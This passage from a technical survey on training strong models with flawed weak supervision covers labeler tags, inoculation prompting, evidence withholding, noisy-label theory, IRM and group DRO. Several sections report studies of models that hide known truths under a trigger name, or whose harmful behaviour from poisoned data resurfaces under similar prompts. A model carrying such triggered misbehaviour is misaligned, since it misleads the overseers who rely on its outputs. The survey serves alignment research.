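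Suppose the student gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, and the supervisor accepts it. Under the acceptance rates in the table, the probability rises to 0.3 × 0.90 / (0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.10), or 79%, if the answer is short. It rises only to 36% if the answer is long, because the supervisor accepts most long answers whether or not they are correct.

Without the true answers, the method must estimate the error rates partly from the student's own predictions. An error that the supervisor and the student share will therefore look like a correct label, as it does with anchoring. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's preferences between replies being too weak to correct many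 labels, and suspect that eliciting those preferences better would have helped.

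## Telling the student who labelled each example

The developer adds a tag to each training input identifying who labelled it, such as "labelled by a crowd worker" or "labelled by an expert". The student still learns the supervisor's errors, unlike in product-of-experts training, where they are modelled outside the student, but it can attribute them to a source. At test time, the developer sets the tag to the most reliable source or leaves it out.

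No published experiment appears to have told a student who labelled each example when the labels came from a weak model. The evidence comes from studies of annotator identity, models trained to make errors for one named person, and training prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour.

### Separating the labeler from the answer

Let t be the correct answer. The probability of a label can be written as

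P(label | input, labeler) = Σₜ P(t | input) · P(label | t, input, labeler)

The labeler appears only in the second factor. A student organised this way has one shared estimate of the truth and a separate model of how each labeler's labels differ from it. The formula assumes that, once the input is known, knowing who labelled it gives no further information about the correct answer. This is true if the developer assigns labelers at random.

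The earlier supervisor favours long answers and accepts 75% of the long, wrong ones. Suppose experts label a random 10% of the items instead and reject every such answer. Without tags showing who labelled each item, the student that best fits the labels accepts a long, wrong answer with probability 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%. That is above 50%, so its more likely verdict is still the supervisor's mistake. With tags, the best fit is 75% under the supervisor's tag and 0% under the experts' tag, so the student doesn't have to average the two.

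Leaving the tag out is less promising. If every training input has a tag, training doesn't determine what the student should answer without one. If the developer removes the tag from a random share of training inputs, the student's best answer to an untagged input is the same 67.5% mixture.

Tags seem to be removable in pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put source information such as web addresses before documents and dropped it at the end of training. This method sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up when prompts were longer. Neither study was about wrong labels.

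Training also doesn't force the student to put the truth in the shared part. The labels fit equally well if t is what the supervisor would say and the expert tag corrects it. Both arrangements give the same answers on the kinds of item that experts labelled, but they can differ on other kinds.

### Models use the labeler's identity

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) added the annotator's ID to every input in three language datasets and fine-tuned BERT on them. They also tested models on examples from small groups of annotators left out of training, and compared the results with random splits of the same size.

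| Dataset | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | Largest drop on unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 10 points |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 5 points |

The gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). BERT could often identify the most productive annotators from the text alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MNLI. A student may therefore learn who labelled an item even if the developer provides no tag.

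However, these annotators also wrote the examples, so the ID partly identifies a writing style. The study shows that models can use an annotator's identity and benefit from doing so, but it doesn't show that they use it to disregard a labeler's errors.

In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) come closer to the full proposal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 shared conversations, roughly 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. They tagged each conversation with its source and, at test time, always gave the model the GPT-4 tag. Its average win rate on three chat benchmarks was 77.3%, compared with 54.4% for Vicuna, an ordinary fine-tune of the same base model. But Wang and colleagues also gave the GPT-4 conversations more weight in the loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tags.

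### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which the name in the prompt determines whether the answer is true. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions, producing 96 quirky models. The training label was correct if the prompt named Alice and followed a plausible but wrong rule if it named Bob. For example, Bob accepts an addition only when the first digit of the result is one too high, and he judges whether a review is positive by looking for words from a list.

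They then tested whether a model's activations still represented the truth when the prompt named Bob. In the hardest version, they trained a linear probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored it by AUROC, the ranking measure EleutherAI also used. The best probe scored 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own labels and a ceiling of 0.87 for one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and 89% when the questions did not also get harder.

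Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth whoever the prompt named, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. This roughly fits the factorisation if the model first works out the answer and then adjusts it for Bob. CCS doesn't need labels, but this gave it no advantage here, since it recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all of the questions.

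These conditions favored the tag, because the fine-tuning data included correct labels under Alice's name and only the probe was restricted to easy questions. A developer who wanted the truth from a quirky model could have replaced "Bob" with "Alice" in the prompt. The probe results are more relevant when no reliable name is available. *Split Personality Training* (2026) continues this work by replacing the external probe with a second persona, trained inside the model to report what the model knows.

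### Asking for the error in the training prompt

If one supervisor labels everything, every example has the same labeller tag, so an arbitrary name carries no information. A tag can still help if the model already associates its wording with the supervisor's errors. Inoculation prompting uses this by requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and removing the request at test time. Two groups introduced it in October 2025.

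Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in capitalised Spanish. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that prompt, but still often in capitals. In a second experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the prompt, the model reliably answered in French.

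A third experiment showed that names can work as tags, but not dependably. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that Alice writes in capitals and Bob writes in Spanish, then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. Putting "You are Bob" in the prompts suppressed Spanish about as well as naming the language did. "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect on capitals, even though the model had learned that association too.

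Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change generally. The gradient from plain fine-tuning, f − w, shows how. Suppose the student would accept a long, wrong answer with probability 0.2, and the supervisor accepts it with probability 0.75. The push towards acceptance is then 0.55. If a prompt describing the supervisor's preference for length raises the student's probability to 0.75, the push is zero, and training on this example doesn't change what the student answers without the prompt.

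The prompt has much the same role here as a bias-only model, so it has the same empty-residual problem if it makes the student predict all of the supervisor's labels.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) tested the method in four settings with flawed training data. The setting closest to a biased supervisor used restaurant reviews. In the training set, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2, while the test set reversed this pattern. Training Llama 3 8B with a prompt that described the pattern recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that named another feature, such as food, worked much worse.

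The labels in that dataset were correct, so a student could fit them without using the shortcut. The programming experiment is a harder test because Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on solutions that hard-coded the answer to one visible test case. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before.

The method requires the developer to know the error in advance and describe it in words. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on agreeing with users' mathematics, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly elicits the behaviour from the model before training. Across four tests, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and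 how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. They also saw preliminary signs that the protection weakens over longer training.

### Leakage and clean examples

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) questions how much of the improvement comes from attributing the behaviour to the prompt. Any fixed training prompt can make a model show what it learned only when that prompt is present, which suppresses wanted traits along with unwanted ones. Varying the wording of the prompt restored the wanted traits but also brought back some of the unwanted ones. A labeler tag could likewise keep the student from applying what it learned from the supervisor's correct labels once the tag changes.

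The errors can also return without the original prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. Inoculation removed the harmful answers on standard tests, but prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt brought them back, including harmless prompts and prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training data came from the model itself or included reasoning. If labeller tags behave the same way, the tag "labelled by an expert" may partly trigger what the student learned under "labelled by a crowd worker".

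The inputs themselves can act as tags. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no harmful answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the question was about a fishing trip. If a supervisor errs mainly on one topic, the student could similarly learn to associate the errors with that topic and reproduce them there.

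*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tend to bring back suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produce activations closer to those of the training prompt. Activation similarity predicted a prompt's strength better than text similarity did, so it might help a developer decide which tags to test.

Adding a small trusted set also helps. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied data in which most examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait together and 5% show only the wanted one. They gave the clean examples varied ordinary prompts, repeated these examples until they made up 25% of training, and used the inoculation prompt for the rest. Averaged over six pairs of traits, this left less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts and more of the wanted one than standard inoculation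 did. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less, so the contrast between prompts accounted for part of the improvement.

Mistakenly treating flawed examples as clean substantially increased leakage, while treating clean examples as flawed made little difference. This suggests reserving the "expert" labeler tag for labels that are almost certainly right. Clean examples were easy to recognise in these experiments because the unwanted traits were things like capital letters or dangerous medical advice. A subtle labelling error would be much harder to rule out.

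### What "expert" means where no expert can judge

The most serious problem with tags is that a student learns the meaning of "expert" only from items that experts labelled. Suppose experts are right on 98% of those items but would be right on only 60% of harder items that nobody has labelled. One student might learn to give the correct answer when it sees the tag, and another to give the answer an expert would give. On the training items, they would differ only on the 2% that the experts got wrong, where the second student fits the labels better. On the harder items, they would differ 40% of the time.

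A tag may therefore lead the student to imitate the best available labeler instead of a poor one. This helps when the labelers differ widely in quality, but it doesn't get the student past the best labeler, which is the goal of weak-to-strong training. A new tag that no training example carried, such as "the correct answer", avoids the experts' mistakes but depends entirely on how the student interprets those words, since claims presented as correct in human writing are ones that somebody believed.

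There is some evidence that models treat reliability as a general trait of the source. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch on equations, each beginning with a token for the agent that wrote it. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. In one version of the data, some agents were mostly truthful on all operators and others mostly untruthful. When a new agent had been more truthful on other operators, the network gave more truthful answers for it. In the other version, agents were truthful on different sets of operators, so the truthful ones did not form a recognisable group, and the results varied widely.

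This suggests that a tag should identify a class of reliable sources rather than a group of specialists with nothing visible in common. But in the first version, the truthful agents had already demonstrated the true meaning of every operator, so the network only had to infer that the new agent belonged with them. Developers need a network to produce truths that no agent has written down, which this version did not require.

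The same limit applies to Joshi and colleagues' test on a real language model, Alpaca, because the people who judged its answers could tell which were true. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to questions that invite misconceptions raised its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 32% to 58%, by their judgment.

### Predicting the supervisor's score and the true score separately

One suggestion from forum discussion of the OpenAI experiments is to give the student two outputs, one predicting the supervisor's label and the other predicting the correct label. A capable student might learn, for instance, that flattery raises the supervisor's score for a reply without making the reply better. It could then account for flattery when predicting the supervisor's label and ignore it when predicting the correct one.

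The weak labels train the first output but don't determine the second. If the supervisor accepts 75% of long, wrong answers, its labels fit two explanations. Either these answers are wrong and the supervisor is biased, or 75% of them are correct and the supervisor is reliable. Both explanations have the same loss, so something else has to train the second output.

The most direct option is to use a set of trusted labels. OpenAI trained a probe on ground truth, and it did better after the student had been fine-tuned on weak labels. The probe was in effect a second output, and the weak labels improved it through the activations it shared with the first. But if the trusted labels only cover items that people can judge, the second output is equivalent to the expert tag. On other items, it could still predict what the people who made the trusted set would say rather than the truth.

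The student's pretrained prior is another option, though as with anchoring, it can't correct errors that the supervisor shares.

The forum proposal also has the student construct new cases on which its rival explanations disagree, and ask people about them. This could settle whether flattery should count, because most people would agree that it shouldn't once somebody points it out. But a person with a firm misconception would confirm it, and the second output would learn the misconception as truth. Another participant in the discussion warned that if the supervisor's mistakes are systematic, a student that gets better at learning how the supervisor generalises will perform worse, at least until it also learns when to trust its own judgement.

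## Withholding the evidence that misled the supervisor

Withholding removes from the student's input whatever misled the supervisor. Without that evidence, the student can't predict the supervisor's errors, so the wrong labels look like random noise and average out over many items. A labeller tag instead adds information to the input so that the student can attribute the errors to a source.

A limited search found no experiment that withheld a supervisor's evidence from a language model trained on the supervisor's labels, though one may exist, particularly among work from 2025 and 2026. The case for withholding the evidence therefore rests on the theory of noisy labels, experiments with artificial errors, and a 1998 method for classifying web pages.

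### The averaging condition

Suppose a supervisor checks software patches for bugs, and each patch comes with a summary by its author. Call the patch x and the summary z. The supervisor reads both and gives a wrong label with probability e(x, z), while the student reads only the patch. Among patches that look the same to the student, the share of wrong labels is

ē(x) = E[e(x, z) | x]

If the patch alone determines the right answer, the label is right with probability 1 − ē(x), so the right answer is the more likely label exactly when ē(x) is below one half. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student's probabilities towards those of the labels, so in that case its rounded answer is correct.

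For example, suppose persuasive summaries mislead the supervisor on 30% of patches, regardless of what the patches contain. A student that also reads the summaries can learn to predict when the supervisor is misled. It can then fit every label and score 70% on ground truth, the same as the supervisor. For a student that reads only the patches, the labels are right 70% of the time on every kind of patch. Its best fit gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, so its most probable answer is correct on every item.

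Averaging requires several labels for each kind of patch. At a 30% error rate, the majority of 5 labels is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 labels is right 98% of the time. At a 45% error rate, reaching 98% requires about 440 labels.

### When the student can still predict the errors

Withholding the misleading evidence helps only if the student has enough other evidence to work out the answer. If the summary reports a test that the student can't rerun, hiding the summary may remove accurate information along with the misleading part.

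The remaining evidence must also not reveal too much about where the supervisor went wrong. Suppose 40% of patches are long, and the summaries mislead the supervisor on 60% of the long patches but only 10% of the short ones. The overall error rate is still 30%, but most labels on long patches are now wrong, so a student that reads only the patches learns the wrong answer for every long patch.

| What the student reads | Misleading summaries | Best score on weak labels | Accuracy on ground truth |
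|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and summary | Spread evenly | 100% | 70% |
| Patch only | Spread evenly | 70% | 100% |
| Patch only | Mostly on long patches | 78% | 60% |

In the last row, withholding the evidence leaves the student worse than its supervisor. Some predictability in the supervisor's errors is harmless, though. If the supervisor erred on 45% of long patches and 20% of short ones, its overall error rate would again be 30%, and the student would learn the right answer for both.

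As with early stopping, a developer can't rely on weak labels to decide whether to withhold the summaries, because a student that copies every mistake in the labels scores highest. But if withholding the summaries makes the remaining errors random, weak labels become a fair way to choose when to stop training.

A more capable student probably needs stricter withholding. It can recognise more kinds of patch, and the error rate has to stay below one half within each kind. It can often recognise hard items too, and error rates on those could exceed one half. It may also be able to guess from a patch what the summary said and what the supervisor concluded.

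The condition can easily fail, as the stolen diamond example shows. A developer could hide the camera footage from the student and let it rely on other sensors. But if most thieves tamper with the camera, most of the thefts those sensors detect will be labeled "safe", and the student will learn to call them safe.

Many of the supervisor's errors also have causes that a developer can't remove from the input. Hiding an answer's length would require rewriting the answer. A supervisor's misconception isn't in the input at all, and the errors it causes usually depend on the question's topic, which the student has to see.

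### Errors concentrated in one class

Misleading summaries are probably most common when a patch has a bug to hide. Suppose half of the patches have bugs, and the summaries hide the bugs in 60% of those. The supervisor is still wrong on 30% of all patches, but it is now wrong on most of the buggy ones. A student that reads only patches would give each buggy patch a 0.4 probability of being bad and approve everything, as in the flawed-code example with the same miss rate.

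The student's probabilities still separate the two classes, however, since it gives good patches a probability of zero. Any threshold between 0 and 0.4 would classify every patch correctly. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive the general threshold for noise that depends only on the true class:

threshold = (1 − share of bad items labelled good + share of good items labelled bad) / 2

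The threshold here is (1 − 0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. The method works whenever the two error rates sum to less than 1, even if one is above one half. A developer with only weak labels doesn't know these rates, but a small trusted set might be enough to choose a single threshold.

### Correct choices with distorted probabilities

In practice, the student's evidence rarely settles the answer completely. Let p be the true probability of "yes" given what the student sees, and let the supervisor's labels be wrong at rate e for both true answers. The probability that the label is "yes" is then

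q = e + (1 − 2e)·p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below one half, q and p are on the same side of one half, so the best yes-or-no answer is unchanged.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that this holds even if e varies from input to input, as long as it stays below one half everywhere. They also prove that if a student's score on weak labels is 2 points below the best possible, its true accuracy is at most 2/(1 − 2e) points below the best possible, where e is now the highest error rate on any input. That limit is 5 points when e is 30% and 20 points when e is 45%. Both results assume the student is flexible enough to represent the best answer to every input.

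The student's probabilities are wrong, however. A student that should be certain of "yes" gives it only 0.7 when the supervisor's error rate, e, is 0.3. Menon and colleagues show that one half is the only threshold the distortion leaves unchanged. A developer who wants to flag every patch with at least a 10% chance of a bug needs a threshold of 0.34 on the student's probabilities if the supervisor's error rate is 30%, but 0.18 if it is 10%.

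Rankings can also change. If the error rate is 40% on patches that are certain to have a bug, the student gives such a patch a 0.60 probability of having one. If the error rate is 10% on patches with an 80% chance of a bug, it gives those 0.74, so it ranks the less suspicious patch as more likely to have a bug. This is a particular problem for reward models, because developers train chatbots on their scores, not just on their choice between two replies.

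### Random noise and noise that depends on the input

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) considers labels that are wrong independently at a fixed rate below one half. A more accurate rule agrees with such labels more often on average, so with enough examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements is close to the truth. The learner doesn't need to know which labels are wrong.

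This reasoning fails when the student can see what misled the supervisor, because a rule that reproduces the supervisor's judgements matches every label. Withholding that evidence keeps the student from learning the rule, which is also the aim of limiting the student's capacity.

Angluin and Laird contrast random errors with malicious ones, where an adversary chooses the corrupted examples. They cite a 1987 result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide class of problems, no method can guarantee an error rate as low as the share of corrupted examples when the errors are malicious. An author who writes misleading summaries to deceive both the student and the supervisor would be closer to malicious error than to random noise.

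Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that when label errors may depend on the input in any way, no method can guarantee a classification error below a level proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy labels requires clean examples or strong assumptions. Menon and colleagues' requirement that every input has an error rate below one half is one such assumption, and withholding is an attempt to make it true.

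### Why noise-robust losses don't replace withholding

If the theory of random noise is so favourable, a developer might hope to get the same benefit from a loss designed for noisy labels. Natarajan and colleagues' other method works this way. When both classes have the same error rate e, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on the true label when averaged over random errors. At e = 0.3, it is 1.75 times the loss on the given label minus 0.75 times the loss on the opposite one. The theory assumes that the developer knows the error rates, although Natarajan and colleagues tuned them by cross-validation in their experiments. Their methods were over 88% accurate on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know these rates the main practical bottleneck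 of such methods and proposes a loss that doesn't require them.

None of this helps if the student can see what caused the supervisor's errors. On patches with a misleading summary, every label is wrong, so the correction rewards the wrong answer with a weight of 1.75 and penalises the right one. The correction therefore pushes the student towards the supervisor's mistake harder than the ordinary loss does.

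Labelling errors in real datasets often depend on the input. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that robust losses and loss corrections largely assume that errors don't depend on the input. It cites a statistical test that rejected this assumption for Clothing1M, a widely used dataset with real labelling errors. Methods that try to select the correctly labelled examples don't need the assumption, but they can also do considerably worse when errors depend on the input, because right and wrong labels become harder to tell apart.

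This probably explains why generalised cross-entropy, a noise-robust loss, brought no benefit in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. Simple arithmetic shows why adding random noise to the weak labels didn't help either. If a developer flips a random share r of the labels, an error rate of e becomes

e + r(1 − 2e)

Flipping each label with probability r = 0.2 reduces wrong labels from 100% to 80% on items the supervisor always gets wrong, and raises them from 0% to 20% on items it always gets right. As long as r is below one half, the more likely label stays the same on every item. This noise makes both the supervisor's errors and the task itself harder to learn. Withholding evidence instead mixes the wrong labels with correct labels on items that look the same to the student.

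### Artificial errors that are easy or hard to imitate

In SciQ experiments by Burns and colleagues, with supervisors that scored between 57.6% and 84.5%, students gained little when they could see all the activation features that the supervisor used, but improved substantially when the supervisor's errors were random. These conditions come close to the two extremes, and ideal withholding would turn the first into the second.

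The same setup could test withholding directly. A researcher could train the supervisor on 300 features as before, but give the student only the remaining features. The student would still learn the supervisor's mistakes if the remaining features also predicted them, which is quite possible because features from the same model are often correlated.

Putting the supervisor's verdict in every prompt is the opposite of withholding, and it reduced average PGR to almost zero with plain fine-tuning. The confidence loss did only slightly better. Its average PGR fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although it still improved noticeably on several tasks. These results show how much damage a cue that makes imitation easy can do, but not how much a developer would gain by removing one, particularly one that only partly reveals the supervisor's answer.

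In another of their artificial label sets, Burns and colleagues put the wrong labels on the items that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence. Withholding evidence wouldn't work for these errors, because a student could predict them from its own knowledge of the task, and removing that cue would mean removing the evidence for the right answer.

In the main OpenAI experiments, the supervisor and student read the same text, and the supervisor made mistakes because it was less capable, not because a particular passage misled it, so there was nothing obvious to withhold from the student. A suitable experiment would give the supervisor extra, misleading material and compare how many of its mistakes students copy with and without access to that material.

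### Co-training

The closest formal result is about classifiers that see different parts of the same example. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) assumes that each part is enough to determine the true class, and that the two parts are independent given that class. Under these assumptions, if one classifier labels examples using the first part, its errors look like random noise to a learner that sees only the second. The noise has a fixed rate for each class, and the two rates sum to less than 1 if the first classifier is at all informative. A weak classifier can therefore train a much more accurate one if the learner can handle random noise.

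Blum and Mitchell tested a related procedure on 1,051 university web pages, 22% of which were course home pages. One classifier used the words on each page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Both started from 12 correctly labelled pages. In each round, each classifier labelled the pages it was most confident about, and both were then retrained on the enlarged set. The figures are error rates averaged over five random splits of the data.

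| Classifier | 12 labelled pages only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

The page classifier halved its error rate with help from labels by a classifier that saw different evidence. But it also trained on its own confident labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding. The classifiers used naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, so the page classifier couldn't have inferred the link text from the page, as a language model might.

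Blum and Mitchell doubt the independence assumption, remarking that their theorem can be read as a reason to find it implausible. Here, the assumption would mean that among buggy patches, nothing in the code is related to how persuasive the summary is. It would fail if a patch's author took more care over the summary when the bug was serious.

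## Training on several supervisors at once

Withholding evidence from the student can make one supervisor's errors look random. Using several supervisors can have a similar effect without withholding anything, because their mistakes differ while the correct answers stay the same. A student that has to fit all of their labels with one rule might therefore learn the truth and none of the supervisors' individual biases.

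The simplest approach is to pool the labels and fine-tune as usual. Suppose one supervisor accepts every long answer, a second accepts every confident one, a third accepts every answer that cites a source, and all three otherwise judge correctly. A wrong answer that is long but neither confident nor sourced gets one acceptance and two rejections, so the student gives it a one-third probability of being correct and rejects it. Pooling fails on wrong answers with two of the features, because most of their labels are wrong. It can also fail if all three supervisors favour length, even to different degrees.

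### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses such differences in degree to identify a bias. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed it for data from several sets of conditions, or "environments" (*Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2019). To apply it to weak labels, a developer would treat each supervisor as an environment.

IRM divides the student into a representation Φ and a classifier w that reads it. If Rₑ is the average loss on supervisor e's labels, the objective is

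minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ for every supervisor separately

If supervisors value length to different degrees, no single classifier can be the best for all of them while Φ contains length, so the student has to drop it. This constraint is hard to optimise directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

L = Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here Φ is the student's final log-odds, and w is a number that multiplies them. If the student's confidence fits a supervisor's labels, changing w slightly doesn't lower the loss, so the derivative is zero. If the student is too confident or not confident enough for those labels, the penalty is positive.

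Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, with labels for whether the digit was 5 or higher. They flipped a random 25% of the labels, then coloured the images so that colour matched the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicted the wrong labels as well as the right ones, much as length does with a biased supervisor.

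On the pooled training data, a student that uses only colour has a confidence of 85% and a total loss of 0.85 over the two environments. A student that uses only the digit has a confidence of 75% and a total loss of 1.12, so plain training favours the colour student. But the colour student's confidence is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, which adds a penalty of 0.015λ to its loss. The digit student has no penalty, so its total is lower once λ exceeds about 20.

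The experiment gave these accuracies, in percent. Because of the flipped labels, no student that ignores colour can be expected to score above 75%.

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Plain, with colour removed | 73.5 | 73.0 |

### Supervisors with different error rates

The share of wrong labels was the same in every environment of that experiment. Supervisors usually differ in accuracy, and when they do, IRM also penalises a student for tracking the truth. If three supervisors are wrong on a random 5%, 10% and 30% of items, a truthful student fits their labels best with confidences of 95%, 90% and 70%. At 85% confidence, its derivatives are −0.17, −0.09 and 0.26. It can avoid the penalty completely only by lowering its confidence to 50% on every item, which amounts to giving no answer.

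Arjovsky and colleagues allow the amount of noise to vary between environments, but require the average label for a given set of causes to stay the same. That works for regression, where noise can be centred on the true value, but random errors in yes/no labels also change the average. A developer could correct for this by giving each supervisor its own error rate in the model, much as a labeller tag lets the student learn each source's errors separately, but would have to estimate those rates.

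### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever group the student currently fits worst:

min over students, max over groups g: average loss on g

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an efficient training algorithm for this. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it samples a group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model in proportion to the sampled group's weight.

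In their experiments, the groups were combinations of a label and a misleading feature, such as waterbirds photographed against land. These are accuracies on the worst group, in percent, after tuning each method:

| Dataset | Plain training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity faces (hair colour) | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
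| MNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

These gains depended on strong regularisation or early stopping. A network that fits every training label has almost no loss on any group, so minimising the worst group's loss changes little.

The labels in these datasets were meant to be correct, so a high loss pointed to examples the model had not learned well. With weak supervisors, a high loss may just mean that the labels are wrong. In the earlier example, where the supervisors have error rates of 5%, 10% and 30%, a truthful student with 85% confidence has losses of 0.25, 0.34 and 0.68 on their labels. Group DRO therefore shifts weight to the third supervisor, which is the least reliable.

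How much damage this does depends on the third supervisor's errors. If they are all random, group DRO ends up training on that supervisor alone. The student can still learn the truth, but it needs far more labels. Now suppose instead that the third supervisor is always wrong on one topic, which covers a tenth of the items, and makes random mistakes on two ninths of the rest. The overall error rate is still 30%. With unlimited labels and a flexible student, the outcome is:

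| Training | Weights of the three supervisors | Probability of the right answer on that topic | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 33%, 33%, 33% | 62% | 100% |
| Group DRO | 0%, 17%, 83% | 16% | 90% |

Pooling would have outvoted the third supervisor on that topic, whereas group DRO teaches the student to copy its mistakes.

As a partial remedy, Arjovsky and colleagues describe subtracting a baseline from each environment's loss so that noisy environments don't dominate. The natural baseline here is the loss caused by a supervisor's random errors, but calculating it requires knowing how common those errors are. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that, under standard conditions, the solution to a worst-case objective is a stationary point of some weighted average of the separate losses. Group DRO is therefore a way of choosing how much weight to give each supervisor, and without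 baselines it tends to give the most weight to the worst one.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Even where the labels are reliable, these methods often fail to beat pooling. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training on pooled data with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO, by training 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. Carefully implemented plain training matched the state of the art across the datasets, and on four of them it beat the best published averages by 0.8 to 2 percentage points.

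This comparison is only partly relevant to weak supervision. In six of the seven datasets, the environments differ in the kind of image, such as photographs and sketches, but probably not in how images relate to labels. Only the coloured digits dataset has environments that resemble supervisors with different biases.

Their advice on choosing settings carries over better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without test data. One option they give is to hold out each environment in turn. With weak labels, a developer could train on all supervisors but one and score the student on the labels of the one left out. If that supervisor is right more than half the time and its errors are unrelated to the student's, the score rises with the student's true accuracy. A student that had copied another supervisor's peculiar mistakes would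 score lower because of them, which wouldn't happen if it were scored on the labels of the supervisor it copied.

IRM's weak results also have a theoretical explanation. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment and others do not. In the linear case, even with unlimited data, IRM finds the ideal rule only if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. If supervisors' biases vary along five features, for example, a developer needs at least six supervisors. With fewer, the student relies partly on the biases, and a rule based only on varying features can have a lower training loss than the ideal one.

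The nonlinear result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the IRM objective and almost always agrees with the ideal rule on the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in sufficiently different environments. A student could similarly look truthful on everything its supervisors labelled and reproduce their biases elsewhere. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but not that training would find it.

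Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several later variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments. That variant has another problem when supervisors differ in accuracy, because it will usually penalise a truthful student for having a different loss on each supervisor's labels.

### Keeping the labels that supervisors agree on

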